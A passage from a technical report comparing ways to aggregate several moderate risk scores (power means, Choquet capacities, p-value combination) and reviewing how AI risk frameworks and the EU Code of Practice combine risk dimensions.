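| Sum of scores, each divided by its limit of 0.7 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 | A, B, C |
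| Number of scores of at least 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | B, C |

A safety score here is one minus the risk score. The single limit of 0.7 catches A regardless of the other rule, so the rules differ mainly in how they treat C and how many harmless cases they also flag.

### Power means

A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

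An exponent p of 1 gives the ordinary average. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain that the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. As p rises without limit, the formula approaches the highest score. For profile C with an exponent of 2, the squared scores are 0.4225 three times and 0.01 twice. Their average is 0.2575, and its square root is 0.507.

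| Exponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 1 (average) | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| No upper limit (highest score) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The exponent p changes how many moderate scores it takes to trigger action. If some dimensions score just under the limit L and the rest score zero, the power mean reaches the threshold T only if the dimensions near the limit have a combined weight of more than (T/L)ᵖ. With a limit of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the required weight is 0.71 for the average (p = 1) but 0.51 for p = 2, so three dimensions out of five can be enough with the higher exponent.

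The low scores also lose most of their influence. Under the plain average, profile C could pass or fail depending on whether its two minor risks scored 0.1 or 0.28. With an exponent of 2, C would still be over the threshold if both fell to zero. But the margin is thin, and C would just pass if its three moderate scores were 0.64 instead of 0.65.

A higher exponent would give more margin, but an exponent of about 5 or more defeats the purpose of the rule. A single score just under 0.7 then triggers action even if the other four are zero, as it would under a stricter limit on individual scores.

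False alarms can be counted as before, among 10,000 cases with five independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.7. The 233 cases with at least three scores of 0.6 or more count as unacceptable.

| Rule | Cases flagged | Unacceptable cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.50 | 490 | 142 | 348 |
| Average of at least 0.43 | 1,936 | 220 | 1,716 |
| Power mean (exponent 2) of at least 0.50 | about 1,000 | about 225 | about 780 |
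| At least three scores of 0.5 or more | 1,447 | 233 | 1,214 |

The power mean catches slightly more unacceptable cases than the average with a lowered threshold, and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. That is a real improvement, but "unacceptable" is defined here by a few fairly high scores, which favours any rule that gives high scores extra influence.

Comparing the power mean with 0.5 is the same as squaring every score and comparing the average of the squares with 0.25. So the exponent only rescales each score before adding and can't represent harms that make one another worse. It also distorts scores that the assessor has already scaled to match the harm.

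Adding harmless dimensions to the list still lowers the score, though by less than it lowers a plain average. Five extra scores of 0.1 bring profile B down from 0.60 to 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the plain average.

### Why the direction matters

Most of the literature on composite indicators is about welfare, where a high score is good. A country with high incomes and very poor health should rank below one that is decent at both, and a geometric mean achieves this. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. The Human Development Index now uses the geometric mean, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe any exponent below 1 as a way to penalise imbalance.

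Applied to risk scores, the same formula makes uneven profiles look safer by lowering their scores. Profile C drops from 0.43 to 0.31. A product with the worst possible score on four dimensions and zero on the fifth has a geometric mean of zero, as if it had no risk at all.

An assessor can correct this in two ways. One is to use an exponent above 1. The other is to subtract each risk score from 1 to get a safety score, take the geometric mean of the safety scores, and subtract that mean from 1. A risk score of 1 on any dimension then gives a safety score of 0, which makes the mean 0 and the result 1, so the worst possible score always triggers action. The protection is weak just below that extreme. If four scores are zero, the fifth has to reach about 0.97 before the result reaches 0.5. Profile C gets 0.49, which narrowly fails to trigger action.

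Some indices start from the average and subtract a penalty for uneven scores. The European Institute for Gender Equality limits compensation in its Gender Equality Index by using geometric means at the upper levels. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (Panebianco, 2025) instead subtracts the variance of the scores divided by twice the gap between the highest and the lowest. For risk scores, the penalty has to be added, which would give profile A 0.32 and profile C just under 0.50. The correction is mild because it can never exceed an eighth of the gap.

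*A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2022) subtracts the penalty when high scores are good and adds it when they are bad. For risks, the simplest version of the formula takes the average and adds the variance divided by the average. This gives A 0.65 and C 0.60, so it would flag both.

But that version can rate a case as safer when its risks get worse, which should rule it out for safety decisions. If all four minor risks in profile A rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the result falls from 0.65 to 0.57 because the scores have become more even. Mariani and colleagues miss this because their calculation of how scores trade off treats the penalty as fixed when a score changes. A power mean with a positive exponent doesn't have this problem, since raising a score can never lower the mean.

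### Sums of ratios and counts

Dividing each score by its own limit and adding up the ratios gives the hazard index again. At its usual cut-off of 1, it flags even five scores of 0.2, whose ratios add up to 1.43.

Raising the cut-off makes the rule usable, but when all the limits are equal, the rule is just a threshold on the composite. With five dimensions and limits of 0.7, the sum of ratios is the average multiplied by 5/0.7, so a cut-off of 3, which would catch profile C, is the same as a composite threshold of 0.42 and gives the same false alarms. The ratios change the result only when the limits differ. If the limit for injury is 0.35 and the others are 0.7, an injury score counts twice as much as the same score elsewhere. Setting weights this way is reasonable if each limit marks an equally serious level of harm, but it is a poor method if some limits come from a law or a contract.

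Poverty researchers often use count rules, like those for childhood adversities. The Multidimensional Poverty Index counts a person as poor when the weighted sum of their deprivations, each recorded as present or absent, reaches a set level. To be counted in the European Union's indicator of poverty and social exclusion, a person needs to meet only one of three conditions.

A count needs only one judgement per dimension, about where "moderate" begins, so plain labels are enough. Adding harmless dimensions doesn't dilute a count, although splitting one risk into three can inflate it.

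The drawback is that a tiny difference in scores near the cut-off can change the verdict. With a cut-off of 0.50, five scores of 0.49 give a count of zero, while three scores of 0.50 and two of zero give a count of three. The rule passes the first case and stops the second, although the first is worse by 0.49 on two dimensions and better by only 0.01 on the other three. Human-judged scores are rarely accurate to 0.01, so the verdict on cases near the cut-off is partly luck.

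Reporting the third-highest score instead of the count makes the cutoff less abrupt. The rule is the same, since at least three scores reach 0.5 whenever the third-highest does, but the score also shows how far each result is from the cutoff. The third-highest score is 0.65 for C, 0.60 for B and 0.10 for A. An assessor could also combine several counts, acting on one score of at least 0.7, three of at least 0.6 or five of at least 0.45. The last of these would catch the five scores of 0.49.

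### Weights for combinations

The rules so far treat all dimensions alike, but an assessor may have good reason to think that privacy and financial harm are worse together, while two other risks overlap. The Choquet integral handles this by giving a weight to every combination of dimensions as well as to each one alone. The set of weights is called a capacity. All dimensions together have a weight of 1, and adding a dimension to a combination can't lower its weight.

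In an example with two dimensions, privacy and money, each has a weight of 0.3 alone and the two together have a weight of 1. A case scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.1 on money. The calculation works in layers. Both risks reach 0.1, so the first layer is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Only privacy rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the second layer is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The layers add up to 0.34, well below the plain average of 0.5. A case that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

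*RIGA* (2023), a paper on learning such weights from a person's choices, gives an equivalent formula. It is a weighted sum in which each combination contributes its lowest score:

result = 0.3 × privacy + 0.3 × money + 0.4 × the lower of the two

The last term, the interaction, is positive here, which *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* (2020) calls a complementary effect. If each dimension alone had a weight of 0.7, the interaction would be −0.4, meaning the two risks are largely redundant, and the lopsided case would score 0.66.

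In profile C, all five scores are at least 0.1 and three are 0.65, so the result is 0.1 + 0.55 × the joint weight of those three. With equal weights and no interactions, the joint weight is 0.6. An assessor who thinks the three risks aggravate one another could raise it to 0.75 while leaving each individual weight at 0.2. Profile C would then score 0.51 and trigger action, while A would stay at 0.26. Because the joint weight of all five dimensions is fixed at 1, the other two would then add 0.25 to the weight of the three instead of 0.4.

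This flexibility matters most when somebody can list the combinations that should trigger action. Suppose that moderate privacy and financial risks together should trigger action, and so should moderate injury and reputation risks. Moderate privacy and injury risks together should not, and neither should moderate financial and reputation risks. No ordinary weights can satisfy all four requirements, because the first two mean that the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold, and the last two mean that they add up to less. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) explains that a capacity and a threshold can represent any such list, and gives an example that needs only interactions between pairs.

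A Choquet capacity requires more judgements than a weighted sum. *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020) compares the n − 1 weights of an ordinary weighted sum with the 2ⁿ − 2 values that a full capacity requires. A version that allows interactions only between pairs needs n(n + 1)/2 − 1 values.

| Dimensions | Weighted sum | Pairs only | Full capacity |
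|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) calls finding the full set "almost impossible", even for a fairly small number of criteria. A panel can make fourteen judgements in a day, but people already struggle to give consistent answers about four weights, and a result that depends on fourteen is harder to check and easier to manipulate. The pairwise version is probably worth the trouble only when the assessor has specific reasons to expect particular risks to interact.

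### Many weak signals

Statisticians have worked for almost a century on the similar problem of deciding whether several tests that each give weak evidence give strong evidence together. They measure the evidence from each test with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant.

Ronald Fisher described the situation in his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. In a passage quoted by Cousins (2007), in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*, he noted that when someone has made several independent tests, sometimes "few or none can be claimed individually as significant", yet together they look too low for chance. His method, which first appeared in the 1932 edition, multiplies the p-values. In practice it is easier to add logarithms:

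T = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If there is no effect and the tests are independent, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so the statistician can look up how unusual the observed value is.

Suppose five independent tests each give a p-value of 0.10. None is significant on its own, but together they are fairly strong evidence, because T is 23.0 and the probability of a value at least that high by chance is 0.011.

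Leonard Tippett's 1931 rule uses only the smallest p-value and corrects for having had several chances to find a small one. With five tests and a smallest p-value of 0.10, it gives 1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 0.41, which is not significant. Tippett's rule does better when there is one strong signal. If one test gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, Tippett's rule gives 0.005 and Fisher's method gives 0.036, because in Fisher's method the four uninformative tests dilute the strong one.

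So Fisher's method resembles a composite, while Tippett's rule resembles a single limit. Wilkinson's later version of Tippett's rule, which uses the second- or third-smallest p-value, resembles the count rule. Cousins lists eight methods and takes the length of the list as a sign that the question is "ill-posed". The methods differ mainly in whether they treat two similar p-values as stronger evidence than one high and one low, much like the disagreement over profiles A and B. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) shows that each of the usual methods is the most powerful in some setting. Mathematics alone therefore can't determine which method is best without some idea of what the danger looks like.

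Fisher's method also relies heavily on the tests being independent. If the five tests in the example were one test reported five times, the correct combined p-value would be 0.10. *Multiple testing* (2026) warns that the method often gives too many false alarms when p-values tend to be low together. In simulations in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Fisher's method had a target false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 31 per cent with 100 dependent tests and 39 per cent with 800. A risk assessor makes the same mistake by treating five scores from the same careless questionnaire as five separate warnings.

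Fisher's method combines p-values, which measure evidence. Dimension scores usually measure harm, so the method can't show that five moderate harms are as bad as one severe one.

### Between many and few

Sums work well for many weak signals because the signals add up while the random noise partly cancels, but a single strong signal is easier to detect with the maximum, which doesn't add in the noise from the other measurements. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) gives rough figures for the difference. One real effect among a million measurements must be around 32 standard deviations for a sum of squares to detect it, but only about 5 for the maximum.

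They also show where each method stops being the best choice. For a million measurements, a sum of squares is close to optimal above roughly 1,000 effects, and the maximum is close to optimal below roughly 32. Between those boundaries, both can fail completely to detect effects that a better method would find. The 73 effects that both the sum and the maximum missed in Kock and Preinerstorfer's construction are in this range.

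The better method is called higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students at Princeton in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5 per cent level and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12 or 13. Tukey suggested testing whether the *number* of significant results is surprising:

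HC = √n × (share significant at 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

A value of 2 or more suggests that some of the effects are real. The psychologist's 11 results give −0.4, and 20 results would have given 2.2. Donoho and Jin extended this by repeating the count at every significance level up to some maximum and keeping the largest value. They proved that, for large enough samples, this works wherever any method could, even when the number and strength of the effects are unknown.

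An example close to one they simulated shows why it helps to count results above the right threshold. Suppose 1,000 of a million measurements have real effects of two standard deviations. The effects add 4,000 to a sum of squares that varies by about 1,400 by chance, which is suggestive evidence. The maximum is useless because noise alone reaches about five standard deviations. But chance produces about 1,350 results above three standard deviations, give or take 37, and the effects add nearly 160 more, which is over four times the usual variation.

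Higher criticism is a tool for very large numbers of measurements. Donoho and Jin found that even with a million, the weakest detectable effects hardly stood out. The method is unsuitable for five dimension scores, which also have no "chance level" to compare with. But the idea of counting at several levels still applies, as in the rule with thresholds of one score at 0.7, three at 0.6 or five at 0.45.

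Statisticians who run both a sum test and a maximum test often merge the two p-values. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) does this with a formula that turns a small p-value into a large positive number and a p-value close to 1 into a large negative number. If one test gives 0.001 and the other 0.999, the two cancel exactly and the merged p-value is 0.5. The paper therefore requires that the larger p-value not be too close to 1. Merging two checks into one number can reintroduce compensation, where a reassuring result on one check offsets an alarming result on the other. Keeping a limit on individual risks and a composite score as separate triggers avoids this.

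### Five formulas and four crypto crises

Direct comparisons of these formulas on real crises are rare. *ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) reports one for an index of danger in cryptocurrency markets. The index is a weighted average of four scores, each from 0 to 100. They cover the concentration of stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), the liquidity of decentralised lending and trading, contagion from ordinary finance, and regulatory opacity. An index of 50 or more triggers an alert.

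The test was whether each formula's score reached 50 in the 30 days before each of four crises: the collapse of the Terra/Luna tokens in May 2022, the failures of the lender Celsius and the fund Three Arrows Capital that June, the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX in November, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

| Formula | Crises detected | Average warning (days) | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
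| Weighted average (exponent 1) | 3 of 4 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 17.7 | 38.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3 of 4 | 17.7 | 37.6 |
| Exponent −1 | 3 of 4 | 17.0 | 36.9 |
| Highest of the four scores | 4 of 4 | 29.2 | 45.5 |

Only the maximum caught Terra/Luna, the largest loss of the four at more than 40 billion dollars. The weighted average peaked at 46 in the month before the loss. At least one of the four scores must have reached the threshold of 50 for the maximum to catch it, but the lower scores pulled the average below that threshold. A separate limit on each score would have prevented this masking.

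In any case, the index's data contained little evidence of the danger. Terra's stablecoin had no ordinary reserves and relied on traders being able to exchange it for Luna. The stablecoin held its price until the collapse began, and Luna's rising price hid the weakness. Farzulla and Maksakov propose adding measures of how well such tokens are backed. They estimate that these might have lifted the index over the threshold, but they haven't tested this on the historical data.

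The maximum detected all four crises, but this is less impressive given that its average warning was 29.2 days in a 30-day window, which means it was already at alert level when almost every window opened. Its average level over the whole period was 45.5, not far below the threshold, so it was probably at alert level on many quiet days too. The comparison includes no false-alarm rate for the maximum. Lowering the weighted average's threshold to 40 would also have detected all four crises, but the published index averages 39, so that alarm would have been on much of the time.

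A power mean with an exponent below 1 can never exceed the average of the same scores, so at a fixed threshold it can't detect a crisis that the average misses. Farzulla and Maksakov chose negative exponents to represent risks that amplify one another. These exponents rank an even profile above a lopsided one with the same average, but only by lowering the lopsided one's score. Farzulla and Maksakov didn't test an exponent of 2 or 3, which could have detected more crises. They also tried a method modelled on the European Central Bank's stress index, which rises when the components move together, and it detected the same three crises as the average.

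They kept the weighted average because readers can see how much each of the four scores contributes to it, whereas the maximum uses only the highest score. They also argue that four crises are too few to estimate anything beyond the four weights. That is a sound reason not to fit an exponent to the data, but they could still have chosen one by judgement, as they did the weights.

Their own checks suggest that the formula mattered little here. Given a day from the month before a crisis and an ordinary day, the index rates the pre-crisis day as riskier 87 per cent of the time. The figure is 85 per cent for the contagion score alone and 88 per cent for the VIX, a standard measure of expected swings in American share prices.

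## How do AI risk frameworks combine their dimensions?

Most AI risk frameworks list several kinds of risk, but few give a rule for combining them. In a sample of twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes, all published by 2024, six had instructions for quantifying at least some risks, and only four had a rule for calculating the overall result.

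Two of those four use the highest level on any dimension as the overall rating: the German Data Ethics Commission's "criticality pyramid" and a human rights framework from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. VCIO, a scheme for describing how trustworthy an AI system is, averages the scores. The fourth framework adds some sets of points and subtracts others. Using the highest level is equivalent to only setting a separate limit on each dimension, so it catches profile A, with its one score of 0.9, but misses profile B, with five scores of 0.6. A plain average catches B but misses A.

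None of the four rules lets an assessor adjust the weights to suit the system's use, although the same shortcoming can be trivial in one use and serious in another. For example, when AI estimates the charging time for an electric car, a sticker may give drivers all the transparency they need, but a doctor who uses AI to classify strokes from brain scans needs documentation of what the system can't do.

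One remedy is for experts in ethics, law and the relevant field, such as medicine, to set separate weights for each kind of use, and for assessors to justify any departure from them. This is sensible for a product that only reads brain scans, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help with problems as unrelated as strokes and car chargers.

### CORTEX: one score for each failure

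Muhammad and colleagues do specify weights for CORTEX, their scoring system for 29 kinds of AI failure:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U stands for likelihood and impact. The five inputs for the setting are the sensitivity of the use (C), the level of oversight it calls for (G), technical exposure (T), public exposure (E) and the risk that remains after safeguards (R).

To calculate U, an assessor rates likelihood L and impact I from 0 to 5. In the published example,

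U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25)

Muhammad and colleagues want this curve to give extra influence to failures that are both likely and severe, but it does the reverse. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The setting also strongly affects the score. For a public chat assistant, the five setting inputs add 0.44 to every score, even for a failure with zero likelihood. The highest possible score is 0.77, so no failure of a chat assistant can reach the "critical" band, which starts at 0.85. For facial recognition in public surveillance, the suggested inputs add about 0.60, which puts even a failure with zero likelihood in the "moderate" band.

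CORTEX doesn't address the problem of several moderate risks, because it never combines its 29 scores. A chatbot with twenty moderate failures gets twenty moderate scores, and the formula doesn't rate it as riskier overall than a chatbot with one.

### AURA: an average and a variance

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores single actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Before an agent submits a web form, for example, a language model can score the action on dimensions such as consent and privacy. AURA then calculates a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest version weights all dimensions equally. Satta Chiris and Mishra also suggest giving 50 per cent of the weight to universal dimensions, 40 per cent to dimensions specific to the field and 10 per cent to dimensions specific to the action.

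AURA also calculates the variance of the scores to distinguish spread-out risk from concentrated risk. A high average with a low variance suggests a broad problem that needs safeguards everywhere, while a low average with a high variance suggests problems in one or two areas. The table applies AURA's equal weights and sample thresholds to the three profiles. It shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is on the same scale as the average.

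| Profile | Average | Standard deviation | Action under the sample thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 32 | Approve automatically |
| B | 60 | 0 | Escalate to a person |
| C | 43 | 27 | Add safeguards |

The middle band helps with profile C, which gets safeguards instead of simply passing. Profile A is a problem because the sample thresholds use only the average, so the action is approved even though AURA's guide to the variance recommends a "targeted review of outliers" in such a case.

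Even a rule that used both the average and the variance could treat very different profiles as nearly the same. A profile with one score of 0.97 and four of 0.295 has the same average as profile C and almost exactly the same variance, but it has one nearly maximal risk where profile C has three moderate ones. A single limit applied to each dimension would distinguish them, and AURA lets users add conditions on individual dimensions.

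The paper's worked example shows why such conditions are useful. An agent is about to create an account on an untrusted website. Consent scores 0.80, but the average is 58, just below the level for escalation, so the agent asks the user to confirm an email address and verify their identity, then continues.

A language model can also choose some of the dimensions while the agent is running, which could dilute the average. Giving these action-specific dimensions only 10 per cent of the weight would limit the dilution.

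### A dashboard with a worst-case setting

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) rate 18 language models on four risks: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded them and placed them in simulated workplaces. Higher scores are better on their dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index.

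Users can switch from an average to a worst-case view, which counts only a model's lowest score across the different versions of each item. This lowers the ratings by 14 to 37 points. Three models with averages of about 72 drop to 50 (Gemma 4 31B), 49 (Qwen 3.7 Flash) and 36 (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). Part of every drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several results can't be above their average, and random variation in a model's answers widens the gap.

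Even with the worst-case view, a good (high) rating on one of the four risks can make up for a weaker rating on another. In the published overview, each developer's total matches the plain average of its four ratings. Anthropic's total of 73.5, for example, combines 85.7 for weapons, 73.3 for cyberattacks, 75.4 for loss of control and 59.8 for manipulation.

A slider adjusts for how capable the model is, using a weighted geometric mean:

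score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability and w is the weight that the user chooses. High values of both s and 100 − c are good, so the geometric mean penalises imbalance as intended. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another has 50 and 20. With w at zero, the first model scores 80 and the second 50. With w at 0.5, the first scores 57 and the second 63, because a weak model can do less damage when it misbehaves. The order changes at a weight of about 0.4, and the benchmark results can't establish whether the weight should be above or below that.

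### What the proposals have been tested on

None of the three papers compares its scores with harm that later occurred, as researchers did with hospital early warning scores.

| Proposal | Weights | Treatment of several moderate harms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 0.35 on likelihood and impact, 0.10 or 0.15 on each other input | Scores each failure separately | Simulations that vary the inputs |
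| AURA | Chosen by the user, equal in the simplest version | Averages them and reports the variance | One illustrative case |
| Systemic Risk Index | Equal for the four risks, adjustable for capability | Averages them | Checks on grading and rewording, and a user survey |

The CORTEX simulations vary each input slightly around its original value, so the typical result barely changes, as expected. For discriminatory outcomes, the median simulated score is 0.769, compared with an original score of 0.770. This shows that small errors in the inputs have little effect on the score, but a formula that measured the wrong thing would be just as stable.

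Emmerson and colleagues also found that the language models grading the answers agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. A human rater judged that 83 per cent of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67 per cent of the manipulation items did. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does *not* represent.

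### Overall risk in the EU Code of Practice

European rules require a judgement about combined risk for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, which come from the most advanced general-purpose models and can affect society on a large scale.

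Under Measure 4.1, a developer normally defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current level. The developer must explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether both each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and later changes. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

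The code applies a separate limit to each risk, as single-limit frameworks do, and adds a check on the combination. One unacceptable risk is enough to stop a model, and several individually acceptable risks might together be enough too. But the code contains no formula, threshold or example for the overall judgement.

The inputs may not be easy to combine either. Measure 3.4 lets a developer express one risk as "moderate" and another as a probability range multiplied by a range of damage in euros. Tiers, like other labels, are hard to compare across risks, since nothing ensures that the second tier for cyberattacks is as bad as the second tier for biological weapons.

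A developer could argue that the overall risk is acceptable simply because each individual risk is. This is the mistake Clemens described in industrial hazard analysis. The code's main protection against it is Measure 7.2, which requires the developer to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and to list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

### What companies' own frameworks do

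Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that criteria for judging the risks together are often missing or only implicit. They list two unanswered questions. The first is what criteria to use when some risks can be measured better than others, and the second is whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The EU code settles the second question for developers who follow it, but not the first.

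Two comparisons of company frameworks fit this finding, although neither was designed to look for a rule on combined risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies. Nine covered two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published the probability or severity scores that an outsider would need to add up its risks.

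In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including a newer version of Anthropic's from February 2026. The companies' thresholds differ even within one area. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model could enable, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's new framework has no threshold.

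Separate thresholds are especially doubtful when one risk can increase another. Anterola and colleagues consider AI that automates AI research dangerous partly because it could worsen other risks, including loss of control. A model just below the thresholds for cyberattacks and automated research would pass both checks, even if the two abilities together were much more dangerous than either alone.

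Small increases in risk can also add up from one model to the next. Many companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each of five releases is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the last is 61 per cent riskier than the original baseline.

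### Can such different harms share a scale?

The argument against a composite score is that these harms may have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues mention economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, loss of public trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski objects that treating AI risk as an aggregate leads to trade-offs across society that can neglect harm to individuals. For example, a fall in cybercrime does not help a person who suffers discrimination. Some established risk standards allow such trade-offs under the principle "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a new risk if other risks fall by at least as much.

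But separate limits can also produce strange results. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A disaster with 40 deaths and 900 million dollars of damage would meet neither condition, while one with 51 serious injuries and no damage would meet the first. Dividing each harm by its limit and adding the ratios would give 1.7 for the first disaster and about 1.0 for the second, but this treats 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to a billion dollars of damage, which the laws don't state.

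Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common measure for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 2 per cent chance of success and a million dollars of damage per success cause 20 million dollars of expected harm. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3 per cent, the total rises to 45 million dollars, so AI adds 25 million. Harms from different types of cyberattack can then be added because they are all in dollars.

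The method doesn't yet cover all the main risks. Even for cyberattacks, the paper uses an estimate of current worldwide damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, and for automated AI research they measure the speed of AI progress instead of harm. Stelling and colleagues suggest measuring harm from cyberattacks in money and harm from chemical and biological weapons in deaths, so adding these harms together would also require putting a price on a life.

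A company can judge some combinations of risks without measuring them in a common unit. Someone who steals a model gets all of its abilities at once, and one trick that disables its safeguards may let users get help with both cyberattacks and weapons. Moderate risks that share a cause like this deserve a joint assessment. In its report to the AI Office, the company could name the combinations of tiers that would change its decision, such as reaching the second-highest tier for both cyberattacks and automated research. The company would need only the order of the tiers to apply that rule, and outsiders could check whether it did.
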